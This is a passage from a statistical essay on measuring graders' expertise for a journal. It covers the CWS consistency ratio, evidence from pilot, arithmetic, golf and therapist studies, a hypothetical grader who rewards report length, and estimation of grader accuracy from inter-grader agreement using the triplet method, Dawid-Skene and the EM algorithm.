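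The hate speech annotators ranged much more widely, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone choosing between two labels at random would agree with themselves at least half the time, so the annotator at 20% must have reversed most of their labels. Carelessness wouldn't cause that, but misreading the answer options might, since the researchers shuffled their order. However, this annotator had passed all the attention checks.

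In the same study, agreement did not fall further between two and eight weeks, though there were few data points. Two weeks therefore looks like a defensible minimum for short texts, but it may be too short for a proof that took an applicant three days to read.

### Pilots and geography students

Memory may be one reason for the disappointing results of an aviation study. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of weather-related flight scenarios. The three groups' CWS ratios did not differ significantly, and the ratio was not related to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

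Pauley and colleagues added a blocking task, which occupied participants to make it harder for them to remember their earlier answers. They ran this version with qualified pilots only. This time the ratio was related to flight experience, and they concluded that the new procedure was probably more valid.

The blocking task may explain the different results, but the sample also changed. The second study had no geography students, so it could not show whether blocking removes their advantage in consistency. That advantage may not have come from memory. Someone who sees little difference between the scenarios and rates them all near the middle will be consistent without remembering anything, and the students did discriminate less than the pilots. The relationship with experience could have appeared by chance in the new sample of pilots, or because their experience varied more. A better experiment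 would randomly assign people from all three groups to take the test with or without the blocking task.

A study described in Pauley's doctoral thesis, *Personal risk management in pilots* (2007), comes closer to this. Participants rated risk from 0 to 100 and did a blocking task between scenarios. The qualified pilots' performance seemed to improve and the geography students' seemed to get worse, as one would expect if the students had been relying on memory. But Pauley describes the study as small and the results as only suggestive.

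She also had qualified pilots take this version of the test and then fly a simulator into bad weather. Eighteen diverted, twelve continued and two crashed. The pilots' ratios were unrelated to what they did, but those who diverted had given higher risk ratings than the two who crashed. Rating every risk 20 points too low doesn't change a pilot's ratio, but it might matter a great deal in the air. Two crashes are too few to establish this, but they are a good reason to look at applicants' average grades as well as their ratios.

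### Disguised and matched repeats

Another way to deal with memory is to change how the item looks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the two responses in reverse order. The ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the attribute. Reversing the order also reveals raters who favour whichever response comes first, because that habit makes their ratings contradict each other.

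Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran disguised half of their repeated texts more heavily by translating them into the annotator's other language, German or English. Self-agreement was 76.9% for the translated texts and 72.3% for the untranslated ones. If people had been repeating labels because they remembered the wording, self-agreement should have been higher for the untranslated texts, so after two weeks this kind of memory probably wasn't inflating the results much.

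Sometimes the material already contains repeats. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which one person analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, where the same stock phrases came up again weeks or months apart. The annotator had no record of the earlier decisions but made the same ones at least 99.3% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit, because consistency is easiest on stock phrases. When the comparison included passages that were only 50% similar, agreement on one part of the analysis fell sharply, since those passages were no longer really repeats.

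Matched items, meaning different items that are supposed to deserve the same grade, can penalize a grader for noticing real differences between them. Suppose the journal replaces exact repeats with matched manuscripts that differ slightly in quality. For the grader with an expected ratio of 9, V is 4 and E is 1. If this grader notices the differences and they add a variance of 1 within each pair, the apparent inconsistency doubles and the expected ratio drops to 1 + 2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 5. An otherwise identical grader who misses the differences still has an expected ratio of 9. The journal would do better to change only things that cannot affect the grade, such as the notation, the typeface or the order of two independent lemmas.

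### Comparisons in place of repeats

Herowati and colleagues propose to do without repeats altogether. Their graders compare items in pairs and state how strongly they prefer one to the other, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. If p(A, B) is the preference for A over B, then p(B, A) is 1 − p(A, B). The method assumes that preferences add up:

p(A, C) = p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 0.5

For example, a grader who prefers A to B at 0.6 and B to C at 0.7 should prefer A to C at 0.8. With n items, each direct preference can be checked against n − 2 indirect estimates, one through each of the other items. Herowati and colleagues treat the direct preference and its indirect estimates as repeated grades of the same pair, and calculate the CWS ratio from them.

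They illustrate this with five invented experts who judge the beauty of four paintings. Expert 4 rates painting 1 against painting 2 at 0.40. Going through painting 3 gives 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.5 = 0.70, and going through painting 4 gives 0.70 + 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.85. This expert slightly prefers painting 2 when asked directly, but the other answers imply a clear preference for painting 1. Expert 3's direct answer for the same pair is 0.90, and both indirect estimates are 0.80. Over all the pairs, the ratio is 52.1 for Expert 3 and 2.4 for Expert 4.

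The method lets graders finish in one sitting, and remembering the answer to one comparison does not directly give them the answer to another. But the assumption that preferences add up fails at the ends of the scale. If a grader prefers A to B at 0.9 and B to C at 0.9, the formula gives a preference for A over C of 1.3, which is impossible. Herowati and colleagues handle this by rescaling all of that grader's values, direct and indirect, to fit between 0 and 1. Because the rescaling is linear, it does not change the ratio, and the grader still loses marks for having strong, sensible preferences.

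The indirect estimates are not independent repeats either, because each one combines the errors of two other judgments and each judgment is used in several estimates. The F-table therefore doesn't apply, and the resulting ratios are not comparable with ordinary ones. The estimates also measure whether a grader's judgments are coherent on one occasion, not whether they stay the same over time. A grader whose opinions change completely from one month to the next could be coherent in both months.

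The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for four items to 21 for seven and 36 for nine. Herowati and colleagues suggest a maximum of seven items, give or take two, which is a very small sample of a person's work.

A simpler version of the test asks graders which of two items is better instead of asking for scores. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), which objects to the time and money that retesting takes, builds on the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Random choices break this rule in a quarter of triples on average. Seven items form 35 triples, so a grader who guessed would break the rule about nine times, and one who broke it only once or twice would clearly be following some kind of order.

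Graders can also pick the best and the worst item from a set of four. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that this method gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale with the same number of annotations. According to their project page, *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, three annotations per term were enough to match the reliability of ten ratings per term. Both results concern the reliability of scores pooled from many annotators, so they support the format but don't show how well it would separate one grader from another.

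### The response scale

A coarse scale hides small differences between items, which lowers discrimination. It also hides most small changes of opinion, but it turns those that cross a boundary into a full step, so inconsistency may rise or fall. The net effect is a lower ratio of discrimination to inconsistency. The table shows this for two graders whose stable opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard deviation of their errors is 1 point for the noisier grader and 0.2 points for the steadier one.

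| Scale | Expected ratio, noisier grader | Expected ratio, steadier grader |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 9 | 201 |
| Whole points | 8.4 | 72 |
| Steps of two points | 7.0 | 38 |
| Pass or fail, split at the average | 3.9 | 21 |

Scoring in whole points barely lowers the noisier grader's ratio but reduces the steadier grader's by nearly two thirds. As a rule of thumb, the scale's steps should be no larger than the random errors of the best graders in the group.

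The same arithmetic makes the labelling studies look slightly better. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time on whether a text was offensive. If their underlying opinions followed a bell curve and they used the two labels equally often, this would correspond to an intraclass correlation of about 0.69 on a fine scale. Many of the reversals could have come from texts near the boundary, where a slight change of opinion flips the label.

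### One grade or several

The journal could ask for a single overall grade or for separate grades on qualities such as correctness, originality and clarity. Graders can be consistent about one aspect of an item and inconsistent about another. The expert in Shvets's study put the boundaries between segments in much the same places each time but often changed the labels, despite having designed the labelling scheme. In two of the three myths, the expert tended to start the same label one step earlier or later, so a simple count of mismatched labels overstates how much the readings differed.

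*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* collected separate ratings for form, meaning and overall impression. Annotators agreed with each other most about form, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for the overall rating and 0.45 for meaning. If the same is true of mathematical manuscripts, applicants will find it easier to grade presentation consistently than correctness, and an overall grade will let them earn a high ratio by judging presentation alone. Calculating a separate ratio for correctness makes this harder, although an applicant who assumes that tidy proofs are correct could still earn a high ratio by judging presentation.

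Grading each attribute separately takes longer, and an applicant who has to fill in ten boxes for each manuscript may stop thinking about them. It therefore seems best to ask only for grades the journal would act on. A journal that wants to sort sound manuscripts from unsound ones might need only one grade, for the probability that the main result is correct.

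## How well the ratio tracks skill, and when it rewards a consistently wrong grader

Researchers can check the CWS ratio against accuracy only on tasks that have an answer key. Weiss and colleagues designed their experiments on mental arithmetic and golf putting to make this check. They ranked the participants by the size of their errors, then ranked them again by their ratios, without using the key, and compared the two rankings.

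### Mental arithmetic

Each of the 20 students saw a pair of two- or three-digit numbers for a few seconds and had 30 seconds to type their sum or product, without paper or a calculator. Few answers were exactly right, except for sums of two-digit numbers. Students had a reason to be accurate, because they earned a bonus for answers within 5% of the correct one, and they knew nothing about the ratio.

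The rank correlation between ratio and accuracy was 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One student's average ratio was much higher than anyone else's, and excluding that student raised the correlation to 0.50. With only 20 students, the approximate 95% interval around 0.46 runs from 0.02 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong.

If the ratio and accuracy both roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.46 means that a journal choosing between two applicants by their ratios would pick the more accurate one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The interval for the correlation corresponds to a range of 51% to 78%.

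The ratio agreed much more closely with another measure of accuracy. The 0.46 is based on the average distance between a student's answers and the correct ones, which reflects any tendency to answer too high or too low. The ratio ignores that tendency, and so does the ordinary correlation between a student's answers and the correct ones, which Weiss and colleagues also calculated. Ranking the students by this correlation gave a similar order to ranking them by the ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (approximate interval 0.67 to 0.94).

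There is a mathematical reason for this. If each answer is a stable opinion plus a random error, then:

correlation of answers with the truth = correlation of stable opinions with the truth × √(intraclass correlation)

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, so the correlation between a person's answers and the truth can't exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation. We can calculate this ceiling from the ratio alone. The table compares it with the actual correlations for the strong and the weak student whose ratios Weiss and colleagues published.

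| Problems | Strong student: ceiling | Strong student: actual | Weak student: ceiling | Weak student: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit + 2-digit | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 2-digit + 3-digit | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3-digit + 3-digit | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2-digit × 2-digit | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2-digit × 3-digit | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| 3-digit × 3-digit | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.22 |

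The strong student's actual correlations are almost equal to the ceilings, so this student's stable opinions matched the correct answers almost perfectly. The weak student's correlations fit the ceilings less well, and several exceed them, probably because a few wild answers strongly affect both the correlation and the estimated ceiling.

Weiss and colleagues found that the ratio poorly reflected how hard the problems were. For example, the strong student's ratio was lower for two-digit products than for three-digit products. But the table shows that this student's answers to the two-digit products also had the lowest correlation with the truth, so the ratio matched the student's performance, though not the intended difficulty.

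How errors add up across problem types may explain some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.46. Mistakes in multiplying three-digit numbers can reach the thousands, while mistakes in adding two-digit numbers are usually small. The hardest multiplication problems account for about 90% of the strong student's total error across the six types. A ranking by average error would therefore mostly reflect one problem type, whereas all six contribute to the average ratio.

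The published absolute errors are inconsistent with the published squared errors. For sums of a two-digit and a three-digit number, the strong student's mean absolute error is 0.08, or a total of about 10 over 128 answers. Even if all of that error came from a single answer, the mean squared error would be only about 0.8, but the published figure is 12.64. The absolute errors must use a different definition or scaling from the one in the paper. Ranking the students by squared error instead gives the same correlation of 0.46 with the ratio.

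Weiss and colleagues also tried another test of orderliness, but it failed. In correct addition, replacing 24 with 64 raises the answer by 40 whatever the other number is, and an analysis of variance can detect departures from this pattern. The size of these departures had almost no relationship with accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.05). Most students' answers fitted the pattern, including those of students who were poor at addition, and large random errors make departures harder to detect. Orderly answers are therefore not always a sign of skill, and the ratio's partial success was not guaranteed.

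### Golf putting

The 12 golfers were aged 18 to 22 and had either played for a school team for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. Each made 42 putts from nine starting points, which were 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5 metres from a cross taped on a flat mat. Accuracy was the distance from the cross to where the ball stopped.

The rank correlation between ratio and accuracy was 0.676, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.90. By the same calculation as before, the golfer with the higher ratio would be more accurate in about 74% of pairs. This is higher than the arithmetic result, but the two samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

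The ratio can't detect a habit such as overshooting every target by 20 centimetres, but the correlation suggests that such habits were not the main difference between the golfers.

Weiss and colleagues also scored each golfer by how close their putts came to the group's average distance for each target. These scores matched accuracy better than the ratio did, with a rank correlation of 0.888 (approximate interval 0.64 to 0.97). In arithmetic, closeness to the group average also did better, at 0.70 against 0.46 for the ratio. Neither sample is large enough to settle which method is better, but the ratio wasn't the best available measure in either experiment. The golf task favours averaging, though, because the golfers were all aiming at a visible cross.

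The ratio may do worse for the journal than it did in these experiments. The researchers encouraged students who thought they were bad at maths to take part, which widened the range of ability. Twenty mathematicians who have all passed a first screening will differ less, which makes them harder to rank by any measure. The journal could use a longer test to make the ratios more precise, but this wouldn't help if the applicants differ mainly in their biases.

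### Groups presumed to differ in skill

Most other evidence comes from comparing groups that people already believe differ in skill. *Empirical assessment of expertise* took this approach when it introduced the ratio. Researchers have since calculated ratios from existing data on auditors, personnel selectors, livestock judges and physicians. Weiss and colleagues count the results for all but the livestock judges as evidence that experts score higher than novices.

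A larger comparison comes from ergonomics, the study of how to fit work to people's bodies. Researchers gave 58 professionals from four occupations written descriptions of jobs and asked how likely the staff were to complain of disorders of the arms and hands. They also tested 148 students taking an introductory course. The ergonomists had higher ratios than every other group, and the difference was statistically significant for all except the occupational health advisers. Ratios rose with the level of training, but not with experience.

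Experience didn't seem to matter for occupational therapists either. In *Identification of occupational therapy clinical expertise*, Rassafiani, Ziviani and colleagues (2009) asked 18 therapists with more than five years' experience of working with children with cerebral palsy to choose treatments for 110 hypothetical cases, 20 of which were repeated. Some therapists were both consistent and good at discriminating between cases, while others were poor at both. The two groups did not differ significantly in length of experience or work setting, but they chose different treatments. The difference in treatments matters more than the difference in ratios, because at most one group's choices can have been better for the children, and the ratio doesn't show which.

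Rassafiani and Sahaf, in *Is Length of Experience an Appropriate Criterion to Identify Level of Expertise?*, reanalysed this study and another in which 29 therapists judged 60 cases. They found no significant relationship between experience and the ratio in either study. However, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant with 18 people and about 0.37 with 29, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. Everyone in the first study was already experienced, which would also have made a relationship harder to find. In Pauley and colleagues' studies of pilots, the ratio was related to flight experience in only one of two experiments.

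Other studies test whether the ratio changes under conditions that should change performance. In simulated air traffic control, ratios fell when controllers had more aircraft to handle. The ratios rose during training, and kept rising after counts of accidents and other errors had stopped improving. A measure that still detects progress at this stage would be useful, because two controllers with no accidents may not be equally good.

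Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006), in *People who judge people*, tested occupational therapy students before and after training in how to prioritize clients. The students' ratios improved considerably. Those with higher ratios beforehand also tended to have higher ratios afterwards and better course grades, which suggests the ratio might help select people for training.

Comparing presumed experts with novices is circular, since researchers must know who the experts are before they can show that the ratio identifies them. Weiss and colleagues admit this and think it is unavoidable in the early stages of research. But in *Decloaking the privileged expert*, Weiss and Shanteau (2012) object that professionals whose assessments almost nobody checks count as experts because of their education or experience. They propose certificates that cover a specific task, depend on performance and expire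 after a limited time. If credentials are poor evidence of expertise, as their argument implies, the ratio's agreement with them is weak evidence that it measures expertise.

It is also unclear which result would count against the ratio. When the ergonomists scored higher than the students, this was evidence that the ratio detects expertise. When the therapists' ratios were unrelated to their experience, Rassafiani and Sahaf concluded that length of experience may be a poor criterion. Either conclusion could be right, but researchers who accept both ways of arguing will never find evidence that the ratio is wrong.

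Before-and-after studies avoid the need to pick experts, but a course that teaches everyone the same rule will probably make them judge more consistently, even if the rule is bad. A course in astrology, for example, might well raise its students' ratios. Course grades are a partial check on whether the rule is good, although a teacher who believes in a bad rule may reward students for following it.

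### Reliable judgments of the wrong thing

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also use astrology to explain why good reasoning is not enough for expertise. An astrologer can reason consistently, and even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour while making predictions that have no connection with reality. Larrick and Feiler therefore require an expert to repeatedly perform better than others. If the astrologer rated the marriage prospects of 20 couples from their birth dates, and did it again a month later, the CWS ratio could be very large.

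Psychologists who study judgment have a formula that shows where the astrologer goes wrong. It applies to judgments about cases with measurable features, such as a patient's symptoms or a report's length. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give this *lens model equation* as:

accuracy = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Here accuracy is the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the correct answers. Re measures how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the correct answers, and Rs measures how well another weighted sum of the same features can predict the judge's verdicts. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high if the judge gives the features roughly the right weights. C is the correlation between the errors in the two sets of predictions. Kaufmann and Wittmann call Rs "consistency", though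 it measures how closely the judge follows a formula.

An astrologer who strictly follows a formula based on birth dates has an Rs of 1, which makes the second term zero. If birth dates don't predict how marriages turn out, Re is 0, so the first term is also zero, and so is the astrologer's accuracy.

A judge may also misuse features that predict well. Suppose Re is 0.8 and C is 0. A judge with an Rs of 0.95 and a G of 0.2 has an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.15. A much less consistent judge, with an Rs of 0.6 but a G of 0.95, has an accuracy of 0.46. If both became perfectly consistent, the first would improve only to 0.16 and the second to 0.76, because consistency adds more accuracy when a judge knows what to look for.

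Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis gives some idea of how much consistency improves accuracy. They collected studies in which researchers had replaced a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own verdicts. The formula weighs the features as the judge does, but applies the same weights every time. Overall, the formulas were more accurate than the judges, which supports treating inconsistency as a fault. But the improvements were mostly small. Among the 39 results that Kaufmann and Wittmann list for medicine, business, education and psychology, the median gain in the correlation with the correct answers is 0.04. This probably understates how much inconsistency reduces accuracy, because the formula also leaves out any insight that a weighted sum can't express.

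### A grader who rewards length

The same problem can arise when people grade AI-written reports. Suppose two graders each score five such reports twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Grader L scores by length, giving about half a point per page. Grader S scores by correctness, but erratically. The table shows the correct grades, which the person comparing the graders wouldn't know.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 | CWS ratio | Mean squared error |
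|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | | |
| Pages | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | | |
| Grader L | 7, 8 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 9, 8 | 37.2 | 16.5 |
| Grader S | 1, 3 | 5, 2 | 3, 6 | 9, 6 | 8, 10 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

L's ratio is nearly eight times S's, but so is L's mean squared error. Giving every report a 5 would have lowered L's mean squared error to 8. Length doesn't correlate with correctness in this set, so L's grades contain almost no information about what they are supposed to measure.

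Testing the two graders on more reports would make their ratios more precise but would not correct their ranking, so the journal would become more confident in the wrong grader.

Choosing L would also be a harder mistake to fix. If the journal averages S's two grades for each report, the random errors partly cancel and the mean squared error falls from 2.1 to 0.35. Averaging L's grades reduces the error only from 16.5 to 16.25.

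An applicant who knew how the journal calculated its ratios could also grade by length on purpose, as L does, to get a high score, because page counts are easy to look up again. The students and golfers in Weiss and colleagues' experiments couldn't do this, because they didn't know about the ratio and were trying to be accurate.

In the formula for the ceiling, a grader's correlation with the truth depends on the intraclass correlation and on how closely the grader's stable opinions follow the truth. The ratio provides only the intraclass correlation. If the graders' stable opinions follow the truth about equally closely, the grader with the highest ratio will also have the highest correlation with the truth. But ranking graders by the ratio can fail completely if they base their grades on different things.

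The arithmetic and golf experiments probably came close to the favourable case. Everybody knew what a sum was and could see the cross. The golfers also saw where each ball stopped, so they could correct a habit of overshooting. Larrick and Feiler argue that people develop expertise through experience only if they get immediate, accurate feedback. Someone who reviews a 100-page proof may never find out whether their verdict was right, so they can keep a bad habit for an entire career.

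### Whether a better question solves the problem

Weiss and Shanteau reply that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. This is a fair description of the index, and it justifies rejecting an applicant for a low ratio, given enough suitable items. But a journal that appoints the applicants with the highest ratios treats a high ratio as sufficient.

The ergonomics researchers later acknowledged that their own index had the same limitation, since judges it classed as experts could still be wrong and therefore not be experts at all. In their earlier result, the ergonomists might have had higher ratios because they understood the risks of each job better, or because their training had given them a shared checklist that they applied strictly. Comparing the ratings with the number of complaints at real workplaces would help separate these explanations.

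Weiss and colleagues add that the analyst needs knowledge of the field to choose the right response to measure. For air traffic control, researchers eventually settled on the time aircraft took to pass through a controller's sector. One might object that anyone who knows which response to measure already has the knowledge the ratio is supposed to replace.

This objection is too strong for golf. The analyst did have to know that a skilled golfer hits the ball farther when the target is farther away, so the distance travelled should vary between starting points. If the analyst had instead measured how far each ball strayed to the left or right of the target line, a perfect golfer would have scored zero from every starting point and shown no discrimination. But knowing what kind of response matters takes much less knowledge than having the answer key, because the analyst did not need to know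 where the target was for any particular putt.

A journal starts in the same position. It knows that correctness matters without knowing which manuscripts are correct, so it can ask applicants to grade correctness. But the grades they give may not depend on correctness. The distance a golf ball travels is a physical fact, whatever the golfer was thinking about, whereas a grade is a statement of the grader's opinion. L could write "7" in a box marked "correctness" because the report has 14 pages. Choosing the right variable therefore solves most of the problem in golf, but in grading the hardest part remains, which is making sure that the grades depend on that variable.

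The air traffic control example also suggests a risk in searching for a good variable. Researchers who try several measures and keep the one that behaves as expected may be selecting a lucky result. With five independent measures, all unrelated to skill, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. Measures taken from the same simulation are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it is still better to choose the variable before looking at the ratios, or to confirm the choice on new data.

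### Changing a feature while keeping the substance fixed

The journal can test whether length affects the grades. It prepares a short and a long version of each report, with the same claims and evidence, and has each applicant grade both versions some weeks apart. Applicants should see the short version first for half the reports, so that any general drift in their grades doesn't look like an effect of length. An applicant who gives the long versions higher grades on average is rewarding length.

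Suppose each of the five reports comes in a 4-page and a 16-page version. L gives every short version a 2 and every long version an 8. Every report then averages 5, so L's discrimination drops to zero, taking the ratio from 37.2 to zero. S ignores length, so S's ratio should stay near 4.8, and S now ranks first.

The ranking reverses because each report had the same length both times in the original test, so L's response to length counted as discrimination between reports. When the length changes between the two gradings, the same response counts as inconsistency. A repeated grading test can include this check without collecting more grades, by varying an irrelevant feature between the first and second appearance of each item. The journal should still look at the average difference in grades between the versions, because the ratio alone wouldn't distinguish a grader who rewards length from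 one who is erratic.

The test can detect smaller effects when the grader's random errors are smaller. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two grades for the same report has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 20 reports, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.3 points, and the journal has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.9 points. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many reports.

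The result can also show how much of a grader's discrimination comes from length. Suppose a grader gives the 16-page versions 3 points more than the 4-page versions, or 0.25 points per page. If the lengths of ordinary reports have a standard deviation of 4 pages, differences in length produce a standard deviation of 1 point in this grader's stable opinions, or a variance of 1. If the total variance of those opinions is 4, about a quarter of it comes from length. The calculation assumes that each page adds the same number of points and that length is unrelated to everything else the grader responds to.

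Checking whether grades rise with page count in the existing data would take less work, but the result would be ambiguous. A report may be long because its author checked more sources, in which case a good grader's marks would also rise with length. Preparing two versions of the same report, of different lengths, removes this ambiguity if the substance is the same. Keeping it the same can be difficult, since cutting a proof to a quarter of its length may remove a necessary step, and padding it may make the argument harder to follow. Somebody has to compare the versions, although this is usually easier than deciding whether the proof is valid.

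The same method works for other features that shouldn't matter, such as the typeface, a confident tone or the author's name. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, found that irrelevant information influenced the judgments of 12 students who already had experience in judging soil, so the problem isn't confined to beginners. Lectures on the problem helped very little, but interactive training reduced the influence and made the judgments more accurate. The training still seemed to have an effect when the researchers retested five of the students more than a year later.

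This was a small study of a very different task, but it suggests that telling applicants to ignore length may not be enough. It also gives some reason to think that graders improve when they stop responding to irrelevant features.

A bad grader can pass the test for length by giving every report a 5. The test also covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. An applicant who ignores length but trusts any proof written in a confident tone would pass, and could also have a high ratio.

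The journal can catch some of these applicants by changing the substance of a report while keeping its length and style fixed. For example, it might replace a valid step in a proof with an invalid one and see whether the grade falls. The journal needs to be sure only about that step, even if nobody knows whether the rest of the proof is correct.

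## Estimating graders' error rates from their agreement with one another

The CWS ratio ranked grader L, who scored reports by length, above grader S because the ratio is calculated from each grader's scores alone. If several other people had graded the same reports by correctness, L's grades would have differed noticeably from theirs. Agreement between graders therefore provides information that one grader's repeated grades don't, and under some strong assumptions it is enough to calculate how often each grader is right.

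### Accuracy from three rates of agreement

Suppose three graders sort a large pile of manuscripts into "good" and "bad", and the pile contains equal numbers of each. Grader 1 is right 90% of the time, grader 2 80% and grader 3 60%, on good and bad manuscripts alike. The journal doesn't know any of this. Suppose also that the graders satisfy *conditional independence*, which means that among manuscripts with the same correct category, a mistake by one grader doesn't change the probability that another makes one.

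Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. Graders 1 and 2 therefore agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of manuscripts. By the same calculation, graders 1 and 3 agree on 58%, and graders 2 and 3 on 56%. The journal sees only these three percentages.

To work backwards, it helps to rescale accuracy:

b = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect grader has a b of 1, a coin-tosser has a b of 0, and someone who is always wrong has a b of −1. With this scale, the rate of agreement between two graders depends only on the product of their b values:

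b₁ × b₂ = 2 × (rate of agreement) − 1

The three percentages therefore give b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.16 and b₂b₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the two products that contain b₁ and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only b₁:

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

So b₁ is 0.8 and grader 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives b₂² = 0.48 × 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.36 and b₃² = 0.16 × 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 0.04, so grader 2's accuracy is 80% and grader 3's is 60%.

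Grader 3 is barely better than chance but still helps show which of the other two graders is more accurate. Grader 3 agrees slightly more often with grader 1 than with grader 2, and if the three graders' mistakes are unrelated, that can only be because grader 1 is more accurate.

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this "triplet method" to estimate the accuracy of noisy sources of labels for training machine-learning models. With more than three sources, each belongs to several triplets.

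### Why reversing every grader fits equally well

The calculation gives b₁² = 0.64, so b₁ could be either 0.8 or −0.8. If the three graders were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, they would agree with one another as often as before. Every manuscript that is good under the original solution would then be bad. Collecting more verdicts can't show which solution is correct, because both predict the same verdicts.

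The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that most of the graders do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits a statistical model of this kind to verdicts from language models used as graders, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. It uses the statistical model to measure how uncertain each verdict is, which is the same in both solutions, but a journal that wants the verdicts themselves depends completely on choosing the right solution.

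A single reversed grader is easier to find. If grader 3 mixed up the labels and was right only 40% of the time, their agreement with graders 1 and 2 would drop to 42% and 44%. Both figures are below 50%, so b₃ must have the opposite sign to b₁ and b₂. Reversing a grader's marks doesn't change the CWS ratio, so the ratio can't be used to detect the reversal.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Few graders are equally accurate on good and bad work. A lenient reviewer passes nearly every valid proof and many flawed ones too. Dawid and Skene allow for this by giving each grader a table of error rates. A lenient grader's table might look like this:

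| Correct category | Says "valid" | Says "repairable" | Says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Repairable | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Flawed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each row adds up to 1. The model's only other ingredient is how common each category is. It assumes conditional independence, so the probabilities for different graders can simply be multiplied:

probability that an item belongs to category c ∝ frequency of c × (each grader's probability of giving the label they gave, if c is correct)

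The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one calculates the right-hand side for every category and divides by the total.

Suppose half of all manuscripts are good, and graders 1, 2 and 3 are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Grader 1 calls a manuscript good, and the other two call it bad. The probability that a manuscript is good and receives these verdicts is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.036. The probability that it is bad and receives them is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024. The odds are therefore 1.5 to 1 that the manuscript is good, a probability of 60%, even though most of the graders called it bad. If only one manuscript in five were good, the same verdicts would give a probability of 27%.

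When good and bad manuscripts are equally common, the model always adopts grader 1's verdict, even when the other two graders disagree with it. It is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote. The weaker graders don't improve on grader 1's verdicts here, but without them the journal could not tell that grader 1 is the most accurate.

### The two steps of the EM algorithm

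We need the error rates to work out the categories, and the categories to work out the error rates. The EM algorithm (short for expectation-maximization) gets around this by starting with a rough guess and alternating between the two. The guess is a set of category probabilities for each item, for example the share of graders who chose each label. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. *Estimate the graders* (the M-step). The frequency of category c is its average probability across all items. A grader's rate of saying k when c is correct is the total probability of c over the items that the grader labelled k, divided by the total probability of c over all the items that the grader labelled.
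2. *Estimate the items* (the E-step). Recalculate each item's category probabilities from the new frequencies and error rates, using the formula above.

The algorithm stops when its estimates barely change from one round to the next. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so it is sensible to try several starting points.

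Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fit the same model to a study in which three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Each reader recorded whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. The last column below follows from the paper's estimates and the formula for an item's probabilities.

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Number of men | Probability of thickening |
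|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| No | No | Yes | 21 | 27% |
| No | Yes | No | 59 | 6% |
| Yes | No | No | 23 | 27% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 11 | 95% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12 | 95% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 99% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 | Over 99.9% |

Walter and Irwig started with the majority verdict, counting a man as a case if at least two readers saw thickening. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 cases, or 14.5%. But this understates the misses, because reader 1's own vote helps decide who counts as a case. If reader 1 and one other reader both miss a man's thickening, he is not counted.

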